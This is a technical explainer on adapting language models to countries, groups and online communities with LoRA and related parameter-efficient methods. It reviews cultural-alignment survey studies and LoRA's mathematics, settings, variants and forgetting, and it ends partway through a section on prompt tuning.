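# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for adapting language models to cultural or community preferences

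## Why communities adapt language models, and what is being adapted

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods change a language model's behaviour by training a small set of added or selected parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers use them, among many other purposes, to move a model's answers towards the views, norms or ways of speaking of a particular country, demographic group, political camp or online forum. The result is an adapter, a small trained module stored separately from the model and loaded with it. Most often it is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's existing matrices.

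### Weights, training and freezing

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by large matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights, and a typical model has billions of them.

The weights get their values in pretraining. A training program feeds the model text and checks what probability p the model gave to each actual next token. The penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, repeating this over trillions of tokens. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens of such text, 85.3% of them from a general crawl of the web. The more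 common a pattern is in the training text, the more common it becomes in the model's output.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they apply the same penalty as in pretraining to written examples of a request and a good answer; OpenAI used roughly 13,000 of these for its early InstructGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model until its answers score well with that network. Both stages usually update every weight, which is called full fine-tuning. The final weights are therefore influenced by the people who wrote the web pages, wrote the examples and ranked the answers.

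A frozen weight is still used in the model's computations, but training doesn't change it. PEFT freezes all or nearly all of the original weights and trains only the small module. The frozen network is the base model, whether it has had pretraining alone or the later stages as well. An operator can unload the adapter to get the original model back exactly, or replace it with another community's adapter. Any slant in the base model remains in the frozen weights, and the adapter works as a correction on top of it.

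### Whose views the default answers resemble

Communities adapt language models because a model's default answers are closer to those of some populations than to those of others. Researchers show this by asking the model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people who took the same survey.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares language models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. Its dataset, OpinionQA, holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with answers broken down for 60 groups. The study measured the probability that each of nine models gave to every answer option, then scored the match with each group from 0 to 1, where 1 means an identical spread of answers. OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000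 and 0.777 for people earning $100,000 or more. With text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, the order reversed, to 0.692 and 0.708. Scores for very conservative and for liberal respondents were almost equal with davinci (0.772 and 0.774) but further apart with text-davinci-003 (0.661 and 0.721). Scores fell for all these groups, probably because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people within a real group disagree. All nine models matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

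Most comparisons between countries use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated academic survey of national samples. Its seventh wave, which began in 2017, has 259 questions on social, political, ethical and economic matters. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) notes that the organisers translate all of them into native or dominant regional languages. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses ten questions from the WVS and its European sister survey that political scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The later version of the study places five OpenAI models on the map with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and all five models were closest to English-speaking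 and Protestant European countries.

Newer models show a similar tilt within Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions from the European Social Survey, twenty times each. They compared each model's majority answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the WVS partly because models have very likely memorised its questions and published results. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten models, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-option question. Protestants scored about 0.05 above Muslims, and the people most comfortable with their household income scored about 0.04 above those least comfortable. Reweighting the national samples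 to a common social make-up left the gaps between countries almost unchanged. These average differences are modest, but their pattern was much the same across models.

A single model's exact position is less reliable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map exercise with twelve models, and every model that answered enough questions to have a position fell in the self-expression half. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, as far as GPT-4o is from the average country in Tao and colleagues' data, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11 at most. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the noise from random sampling and rewording was larger than the differences between models. The Western lean is well supported, but any claim that one model is closer to Jordan than another requires testing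 with many prompts.

A community also cannot rely on a model built in its own country to reflect its values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared the American Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B-v3 and the Chinese Qwen3-4B with World Values Survey respondents from all three countries, and no model favoured its own country's respondents. Qwen3-4B did worst of all on the Chinese population, scoring 0.436 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch. It is also much the smallest of the three models, which could also help explain the score.

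### What stands in for a culture or a community

These studies measure proxies for culture, not culture as an anthropologist would understand it. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The definition was implicit in the proxies their datasets used: 37 of the papers used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. The choice of proxies also follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, hardly appears. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) adds a point from social science, that people should have the power to define their own cultural belonging, which they lose when researchers choose the categories.

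In the work on adapters, "community" has at least four meanings. The most common is a country. National samples are large and public, but a national average hides differences among the people in that country. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how well individual respondents matched a model. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, and adding 15 social characteristics such as education, religion and income raised the highest figure to 43%. An adapter for "Poland" doesn't account for those characteristics unless its makers include them.

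Czolgowski and Iyasele work instead with 63 demographic cells, each a combination of country, sex, age group and education. Finer cells describe people better but contain fewer respondents, which makes the target less stable. Even a cell with many respondents is a poor guide to any individual in it. Hu and Collier, whom Czolgowski and Iyasele cite, found that such attributes accounted for less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements in most of the subjective tasks they examined.

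Defining a community by political camp, such as the Democrats or the "very conservative" respondents in OpinionQA, has the advantage that people choose the label themselves, but it ignores disagreement within the camp. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which they describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

The writing of online groups shows their tone and vocabulary, which no survey records. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) treat 6,919 Reddit forums as communities and infer what each one prefers from the votes on its comments. Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so they have to estimate the underlying counts. The data leave out people who read without voting, and the age, country and class of those who do vote are unknown. Models did worse on forums with few subscribers, which have the most to gain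 from an adapter.

Adapting a model to any group requires deciding which aspects of the group it should reflect, such as values, norms, factual knowledge, or language and dialect. A model can get any of these right and the others wrong. For users in Jordan, values include how much religion should count in public life, and norms include when a guest may politely refuse more coffee. Factual knowledge includes what people cook for a particular feast, and language and dialect include whether the model replies in everyday Jordanian or formal written Arabic.

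The gap between language and values is the best documented. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. Switching from English to another language changed many answers, but on average it brought only Gemini's closer to those of people interviewed in that language; the other three models' answers moved slightly further away. The study also tested Jais-2-8B-Chat, a model made for Arabic. When asked to predict how someone from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco would reply, Jais gave answers further from the national ones than its default answers in English, while all four general models improved. Jais is a small model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an adapter trained on a community's prose may not reflect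 its opinions, and one trained on survey answers may not be able to write in its dialect.

### Three kinds of pluralism

"Representing a community" can mean several things, even when everyone agrees who the community is. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings, and later work has largely kept its terms. One of Tao and colleagues' ten questions illustrates the difference. It asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent does not mind. Suppose that in some community 60% say good, 25% do not mind and 15% say bad.

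A model with Overton pluralism lays out all the reasonable positions in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public finds acceptable. Asked about respect for authority, the model might reply that some people think it keeps order, some think it protects abuse, and some have no strong view. This approach suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance.

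Under steerable pluralism, the model answers as the chosen group would, and in this example the natural reply is "good". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural alignment among the popular uses of this form. The answer must be faithful to the group, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is not enough for the answer to change when the group's name appears. The difficulty in the example is that two in five members would not have said "good".

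Under distributional pluralism, a model should reproduce the full spread of a group's answers. If 60% of the group says "good", 25% "don't mind" and 15% "bad", the model should give those answers about 60, 25 and 15 times in a hundred runs. Formally, $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$, where $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x for group g, and $P_H$ is the share of people in the group who gave that answer. This is the right aim for simulating a survey but an odd one for a chatbot, whose user sees only one sampled answer. An adapter that always answers "good" would fully meet the steerable standard, if the target is the group's most common answer, but would clearly fail the distributional one.

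### Persona prompts, the cheap alternative

Adapting a model does not necessarily require training. A persona prompt, which tells the model whose perspective to answer from, changes no weights. It costs almost nothing and works on commercial models whose weights only the company can access.

Prompting also works only in part. Santurkar and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 500 contentious questions. The prompts gave the group's label as the answer to an earlier survey question, included it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models moved somewhat closer to each group, but by similar amounts, so the original inequalities between groups remained. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in a given country. The average distance on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but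 Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. For 29% of countries, the prompt brought no improvement or increased the distance.

The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's default answers were on average 0.34 away from the national distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model to "answer as if you are from" the country reduced this distance by 0.031, while asking how someone from that country would answer reduced it by 0.073. The second prompt also worked better for Gemini and Qwen, but the two worked equally well for Claude. Because the team compared one answer per question with a whole population's distribution of answers, the distance could not reach zero, so these reductions are better than they look. Automatic search for better prompts helps further, though according to *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language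 Models* (2026) it still fails for some countries.

An adapter should therefore be compared with the same base model given a good persona prompt, because beating that model with no prompt shows rather little.

### Objections to adapting at all

Some of the researchers who measured the skew are wary of removing it. An adapter for a broadly defined group may learn a stereotype and hide the differences among the people it is meant to represent. An adapter that reflects the group's views accurately may be worse. Santurkar and colleagues say closer alignment is undesirable when it means matching a group's racist views, for example, and they warn in a policy brief that steering towards a group can deepen polarisation and create echo chambers. Distributional training has a similar problem, since it reproduces a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

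The reply to these objections is that leaving a model unadapted is also a choice of whose views to serve. Sorensen and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training fits the average rater and treats other people's disagreement as noise. Lin and Wei add that a separate model for each person would be expensive and have too little data to learn from, which makes the community a workable level between the individual and the whole population. On the charge of prejudice, Sorensen and colleagues would allow adaptation but exclude hateful positions. Where a group is too broad, they suggest considering combinations of attributes. The stereotyping objection seems to me harder to answer, because a narrower group has fewer members to learn from.

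## How low-rank adaptation works

LoRA adds a small trained correction to the output Wx that a frozen weight matrix W produces from a list of numbers x. Hu, Shen and colleagues devised the method at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021) for GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights made it impractical to store a separate fine-tuned copy for every use. An organisation that wants one version of a model for each of thirty countries has the same problem on a smaller scale.

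### The equation

Let W have d rows and k columns, so that it takes in k numbers and gives out d. Full fine-tuning changes all d × k entries. LoRA restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The rank r is small, usually between 8 and 64, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction.

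In the simplest case, rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. Multiplying a by the input gives one number, which is large when the input points in the direction of a, and the adapter adds b times that number to the output. If the inputs to some matrix pointed along a whenever a prompt concerned respect for authority, training could set b so that the output moves towards the answer a community favours. Real directions seldom have such a clear meaning. An adapter of rank r has r such pairs, and their corrections add up: $BA = b_1a_1 + \dots + b_ra_r$. It can respond to at most r directions in the matrix's input, whereas full fine-tuning can change the response to all of them.

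A and B have few entries because one dimension of each is the rank, which is small. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, 1/128 as many.

Hu and colleagues expected such a restricted change to be enough because earlier evidence suggested that fine-tuning needs only a few independent directions. To see what their adapters had done to GPT-3, they measured how strongly the frozen query matrix in the 48th of its 96 layers already acted along the four directions of a rank-4 adapter's change. The strength was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest. The adapter's change had a size of 6.91, about 21 times the matrix's original strength along the adapter's directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned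 in pretraining but did not emphasise. If cultural adapters work the same way, they should be better at bringing out what the base model already learned about a community than at teaching it something new.

### Why B starts at zero

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model gives the same answers as the base model until the first update.

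Setting both matrices to zero would also have that effect, but training would never begin. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W', the table of numbers that says how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry. The chain rule gives the gradients of the two thin matrices:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

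The gradient for each matrix, A or B, has the other as a factor, so if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would train. If A instead starts with random values and B starts at zero, B changes at the first step, and A begins to change once B is no longer zero.

After one plain gradient step with learning rate η, full fine-tuning has changed W by −ηG. LoRA has changed B to $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$, which changes the whole matrix by $-\eta(\frac{\alpha}{r})^2\,G A^\top A$. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of G that lies along A's r directions, so *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor. Most people train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every step, so the correspondence is looser in practice.

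### Merging the adapter or keeping it apart

After training, an operator can replace W with W + (α/r)BA. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W, apart from rounding error. The operator can also store A and B separately and add (α/r)BAx to Wx for each request. This takes some extra computation, but it lets one copy of the base model serve several communities at once.

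### Counting the parameters of a real adapter

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. The query, key, value and output matrices belong to attention, which lets each token use information from earlier ones. The gate, up and down matrices form the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. A rank-r adapter on a matrix has r × (input size + output size) parameters.

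| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 81,920 |
| Output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 294,912 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 294,912 |
| One layer | | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers this comes to 41,943,040 parameters, which is about 0.5% of the model's 8 billion and equals the number of weights in the four attention matrices of a single layer. An adapter on only the query and value matrices, a common choice in early work, has 212,992 parameters per layer and 6,815,744 in total, less than 0.1% of the model. Both totals grow in proportion to the rank.

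### Does LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3. With 4.7 million trained parameters, LoRA scored 73.4% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, and 91.7% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% and 89.5%. Rank made little difference, with adapters on the query and value matrices scoring 73.4% on WikiSQL at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

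On harder material, LoRA needed a higher rank to match full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming questions with answers and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. After four passes through the data, models trained with LoRA solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. The best full fine-tuning run solved 49.7%. On a broad mixture of chat and other tasks, however, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning.

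Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) tested where the boundary lies. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, a collection of instructions and answers, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and also ran full fine-tuning for comparison. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, separately for every condition because a shared rate would have favoured one method. They compared the runs by their loss, the −log p penalty that training minimises.

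On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA of sufficient rank followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Their loss kept falling, but each additional example reduced it by less. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

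Loss is a clean measure for this purpose, but it measures only indirectly how well a model represents a community. Two models with the same average loss may still differ on the questions where that community disagrees with its neighbours.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab explains when low ranks fall behind by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the adapter's capacity. It cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A language model's loss is typically around 1 bit per token on the first pass through the data, so a dataset needs at most about one bit of storage for each token the model must learn to predict.

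By this estimate, the rank-16 adapter above can store about 84 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrices has 2.6 million parameters and can store about 5 million bits.

Datasets for cultural adaptation usually hold between a thousand and a hundred thousand examples. If each example asks the model to choose one of five survey options, it carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so 100,000 examples carry at most 230,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter can hold over twenty times that. If each example is instead a written answer of 200 tokens, at about one bit per token, a thousand examples carry about 200,000 bits. A hundred thousand carry about 20 million, which is too much for a rank-1 adapter but only a quarter of what a rank-16 adapter should hold.

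Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity. In the simple form that Thinking Machines Lab tested, each attempt at a problem earns one reward, which provides about one bit of information. The lab's run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, therefore supplied about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

A project that trains on every post from a large forum falls outside this regime. Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code. With all 20 billion, LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% on HumanEval, while full fine-tuning scored 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had roughly matched LoRA's score with 4 billion tokens.

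The estimate could be too high or too low. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from artificial data and very long training, so adapters may hold less in practice, but learning a dataset's general pattern also takes less room than memorising it word for word. The programming result shows that the estimate is unreliable near its limit. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B has room for about 80 million bits and the programming questions and answers run to 73 million tokens, so the data should just have fitted, yet rank 16 fell well short.

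The estimate also leaves out how unfamiliar the material is to the model. Hu and colleagues expected a small rank to fail if the new task were in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining. Biderman and colleagues also suggest that lower ranks did better on maths than on programming because English maths problems are closer to the pretraining text. A low rank is therefore probably enough for survey answers in English, but may be too low for a dialect that barely appears on the web. With small cultural datasets, the more likely problem is a rank that is too high, because an adapter that can memorise a thousand answers can fit them without learning anything that applies to new questions.

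### Choosing the settings

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, partly for simplicity, and many later projects copied them. The evidence now favours adapting all seven matrices, including those in the MLP. Thinking Machines Lab found that an MLP-only adapter at rank 128 clearly outperformed an attention-only adapter at rank 256, although the two have about the same number of parameters. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the MLP brought no further gain. The lab saw the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token), and Biderman and colleagues also traced most of the gain to the MLP. This is probably because the matrices with the most weights have the most influence on how a model responds to a small amount of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP holds about 81% of the weights in the seven matrices.

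For a small cultural dataset, a LoRA rank of 8 or 16 on all matrices should normally be enough. A higher rank uses more memory and may add less capacity than expected. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) measured the effective rank of trained adapters, which is higher when an adapter's change is spread more evenly over its directions. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with a configured rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. Effective rank fell as a share of configured rank as the configured rank rose.

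**Alpha.** The factor α/r keeps the size of the correction steady when the rank changes. BA is a sum of r terms, each expected to change by the same amount at the first training step, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. This is why the best learning rate in Thinking Machines Lab's runs changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

Practitioners disagree about how to set α. Biderman and colleagues recommend α = 2r, and at rank 256 they found that α = 512 beat both 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it. Both conventions give α = 32 at rank 16, so the disagreement matters only at high ranks. Under Adam, doubling α has the same effect as doubling the learning rate of B, so it makes sense to fix α by convention and tune the learning rate instead.

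The learning rate decides whether an adapter works more often than any other setting. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on maths problems, changing only the learning rate. Accuracy rose from 6.9% at a learning rate of 0.000011 to 17.5% at 0.0002 and 20.5% at 0.00063, then fell to 13.3% at 0.002 and 1.5% at 0.0036.

The best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fitted a ratio of 9.8 across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and Biderman and colleagues had earlier found a difference of about one order of magnitude. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of why the ratio is about ten.

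Short runs may need an even higher learning rate, around fifteen times that of full fine-tuning for runs under about 100 steps, though Thinking Machines Lab describes the evidence for this as preliminary. B starts at zero, and while it is small, changes to A have almost no effect on the output, so the adapter learns slowly at first. Cultural datasets are often small, so training runs on them can be this short. One pass through a thousand examples in batches of sixteen takes only 63 steps.

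A batch is the group of examples whose gradients the training program averages before each update. Thinking Machines Lab found, on 10,000 reasoning examples, that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so using small batches avoids the problem. Batch size also changes the best learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tested Gemma, the best rate rose from 0.0002 with batches of 16 to 0.0011 with batches of 128, while the best accuracy stayed at about 20%. They advise fixing a small or medium batch size and tuning the learning rate.

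### Variants of LoRA

He and colleagues built software that implements more than 50 variants of LoRA. They sort the variants into four groups, according to whether a variant alters the rank, the optimisation or the starting values, or combines several adapters in a mixture.

Among the variants that change the structure, the best known is DoRA, which separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction. LoRA's product changes the direction, and a separate set of trained numbers, m, sets the lengths:

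$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

Here the bars stand for the length of each column. VeRA instead reduces the number of trainable parameters. All layers share one pair of random, frozen matrices, and training adjusts only two short lists of scaling factors for each layer's matrices. AdaLoRA switches off the less important directions during training, so different matrices end up with different ranks. LoRA+ keeps LoRA's structure but gives B a higher learning rate than A.

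Other variants change only the initial values of B and A. PiSSA uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of orthogonal rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. It puts the r largest pieces of W into B and A and freezes the remainder, so training begins with the most influential part of W. MiLoRA does the same with the r smallest pieces, on the theory that they matter least to what the model has already learned. LoRA-GA takes its starting directions from the gradient on a sample of the new data.

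The papers that introduced these methods reported large gains over LoRA, including up to 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions and about 10% for PiSSA on school maths problems. Lee and colleagues suspected that poorly tuned baselines explained much of these gains. Of the 64 papers on LoRA variants they checked, 46 used a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then retested nine variants, including DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA-GA, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

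Most of the variants' advantage over plain LoRA disappeared. With Qwen3-0.6B on maths, the best and worst of the ten methods, including plain LoRA, were 0.84 percentage points apart. In tests of four of the variants on models with up to 13 billion parameters, the gap at rank 128 never exceeded 1.81 points. He et al. independently reached much the same conclusion from over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, finding that properly tuned LoRA matches or beats most of them.

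The variants differ in the learning rate they need. PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of LoRA's in the Qwen3 test, and Lee and colleagues traced this to the curvature of the loss at the starting point. A large step overshoots where the loss curves sharply, so the best rate falls as curvature rises, and PiSSA's starting point had roughly ten times the curvature of LoRA's. PiSSA will therefore do better in a study that runs both methods at PiSSA's best rate, but LoRA may do better if both run at LoRA's best rate.

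The remaining differences are small. DoRA beat plain LoRA by up to 1.1 points on maths at rank 8, while PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks up to 32 and was slightly ahead only from rank 128. None of these tests involved cultural data. Lee and colleagues also mention a variant they did not test, LoRA-One, which had kept an advantage of about 2% after a full search of learning rates. Plain LoRA is a reasonable default for cultural work, and a reported gain from a variant deserves little weight unless the study tuned both methods.

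### What the model forgets

Training a model on new material can damage abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting. Unloading a separate adapter restores those abilities, but they remain impaired while the adapter is loaded to give users the community's perspective.

In "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of commonsense reasoning and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model's score had fallen to 41.4%, while the model trained with LoRA at rank 64 still scored 50.9%. After training on maths, the difference nearly disappeared, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256. Models trained at higher ranks learned more and forgot more, so the choice of rank partly controls the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

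They also drew 50 solutions to each programming problem and counted how many were different. Full fine-tuning reduced the variety compared with the base model, and LoRA reduced it less. The measure is crude, since programs that differ only in layout count as different. But an adapter meant to reproduce the spread of opinion in a community needs a model that still gives varied answers, so LoRA may have an advantage here.

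*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) challenged the idea that LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had compared each method at the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. Liu and colleagues compared learning and forgetting across a range of rates and at intermediate stages of each run. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. A lower learning rate was enough, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. When they looked only at the rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the 2024 result.

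So the two findings are compatible. Either method can protect the model by keeping the change small, and the low rank itself offers no special protection. The challenge from Liu and colleagues is limited, however, because they tested only the very small GPT-2 and, at the scale of 7 billion parameters, only maths. Biderman and colleagues had already judged full fine-tuning the better trade-off for maths. They had found LoRA preferable for programming, and no test at that scale has overturned this. The question makes little practical difference to most communities, because they choose LoRA for its cost.

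### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause of forgetting in the weight matrices. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix before and after training and compared the directions with the largest singular values. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of these directions closely resembled one from the original matrix, but after LoRA, some resembled none of them, and the team called these intruder dimensions. A direction in the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

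Models with more intruders tended to forget more. In RoBERTa, a small, older model, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 across learning rates and stages of training. In Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. To test for a causal link, the team shrank the largest intruder in each matrix of trained models. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore caused some forgetting that was not necessary for learning the new task.

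The number of intruder dimensions depends on the training settings. High learning rates produced many, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 for all ranks also produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than setting α = 2r. Performance on the new task was the same either way, so testing only the target questions would not reveal the difference.

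Intruder dimensions also accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. The LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, especially at the lowest ranks. Adapting a model to one country and then training the merged model on a second would probably cause similar forgetting. Training a separate adapter for each community on the unchanged base model avoids this problem.

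Later work casts doubt on whether intruders fully explain forgetting. Sawada and Goyal found that every method that learned its new material well, including full fine-tuning of the selected matrices, placed most of its weight on directions without a close counterpart in the original model. They measured the intruders' total weight, while Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among the ten largest directions, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But when Sawada and Goyal added a penalty that made LoRA spread its change more evenly, forgetting fell sharply even though the intruders' share stayed about the same (97% compared with 96%). Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts worse, fell from 19.6 to 14.65, and the model fitted its training data slightly better. How evenly an adapter spreads its change may therefore matter more than whether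 its directions are new.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, use another method to limit forgetting. Before training, they use a small sample of general text to estimate how sensitive the model's existing abilities are to each adapter parameter. During training, they penalise changes to the parameters with the highest sensitivity. A single number sets the strength of the penalty. With a Llama model trained on maths, the method gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. A community project without access to the original pretraining data could use it, since a modest substitute sample is enough.

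## Soft prompts, bottleneck layers and other small trainable modules

LoRA corrects the output of the model's existing matrices. Other PEFT methods instead add trainable vectors to the input or to every layer, small extra layers, or factors that scale the model's activations. Most train fewer parameters than a LoRA adapter. The parameter counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Prompt tuning

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers (4,096 in this model). A persona prompt is therefore a row of vectors, each of which has to come from the model's fixed vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that restriction. They put p free vectors in front of the embedded text and trained only those, by ordinary gradient descent. If P holds the p trained vectors and X the n vectors of the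 text, the frozen model receives

$$[P; X], \qquad P \in \mathbb{R}^{p \times d},\; X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}$$

The trained vectors form a soft prompt. A prompt of p vectors of width d has p × d parameters, so twenty vectors of width 4,096 have 81,920. That is about 0.001% of the model's parameters and 1/512 of those in a rank-16 LoRA adapter on all seven matrices. At 2 bits per parameter, the soft prompt could store about 70,000 answers to five-option questions, though the 2-bit figure comes from ordinary weights and may not hold for input vectors.

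Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts of 1 to 150 vectors with Google's T5 models on a set of English comprehension tasks. Using more than 20 vectors improved results only slightly. Small models did much worse with a soft prompt than with full fine-tuning, but the gap disappeared at 11 billion parameters, where even a single vector worked well.

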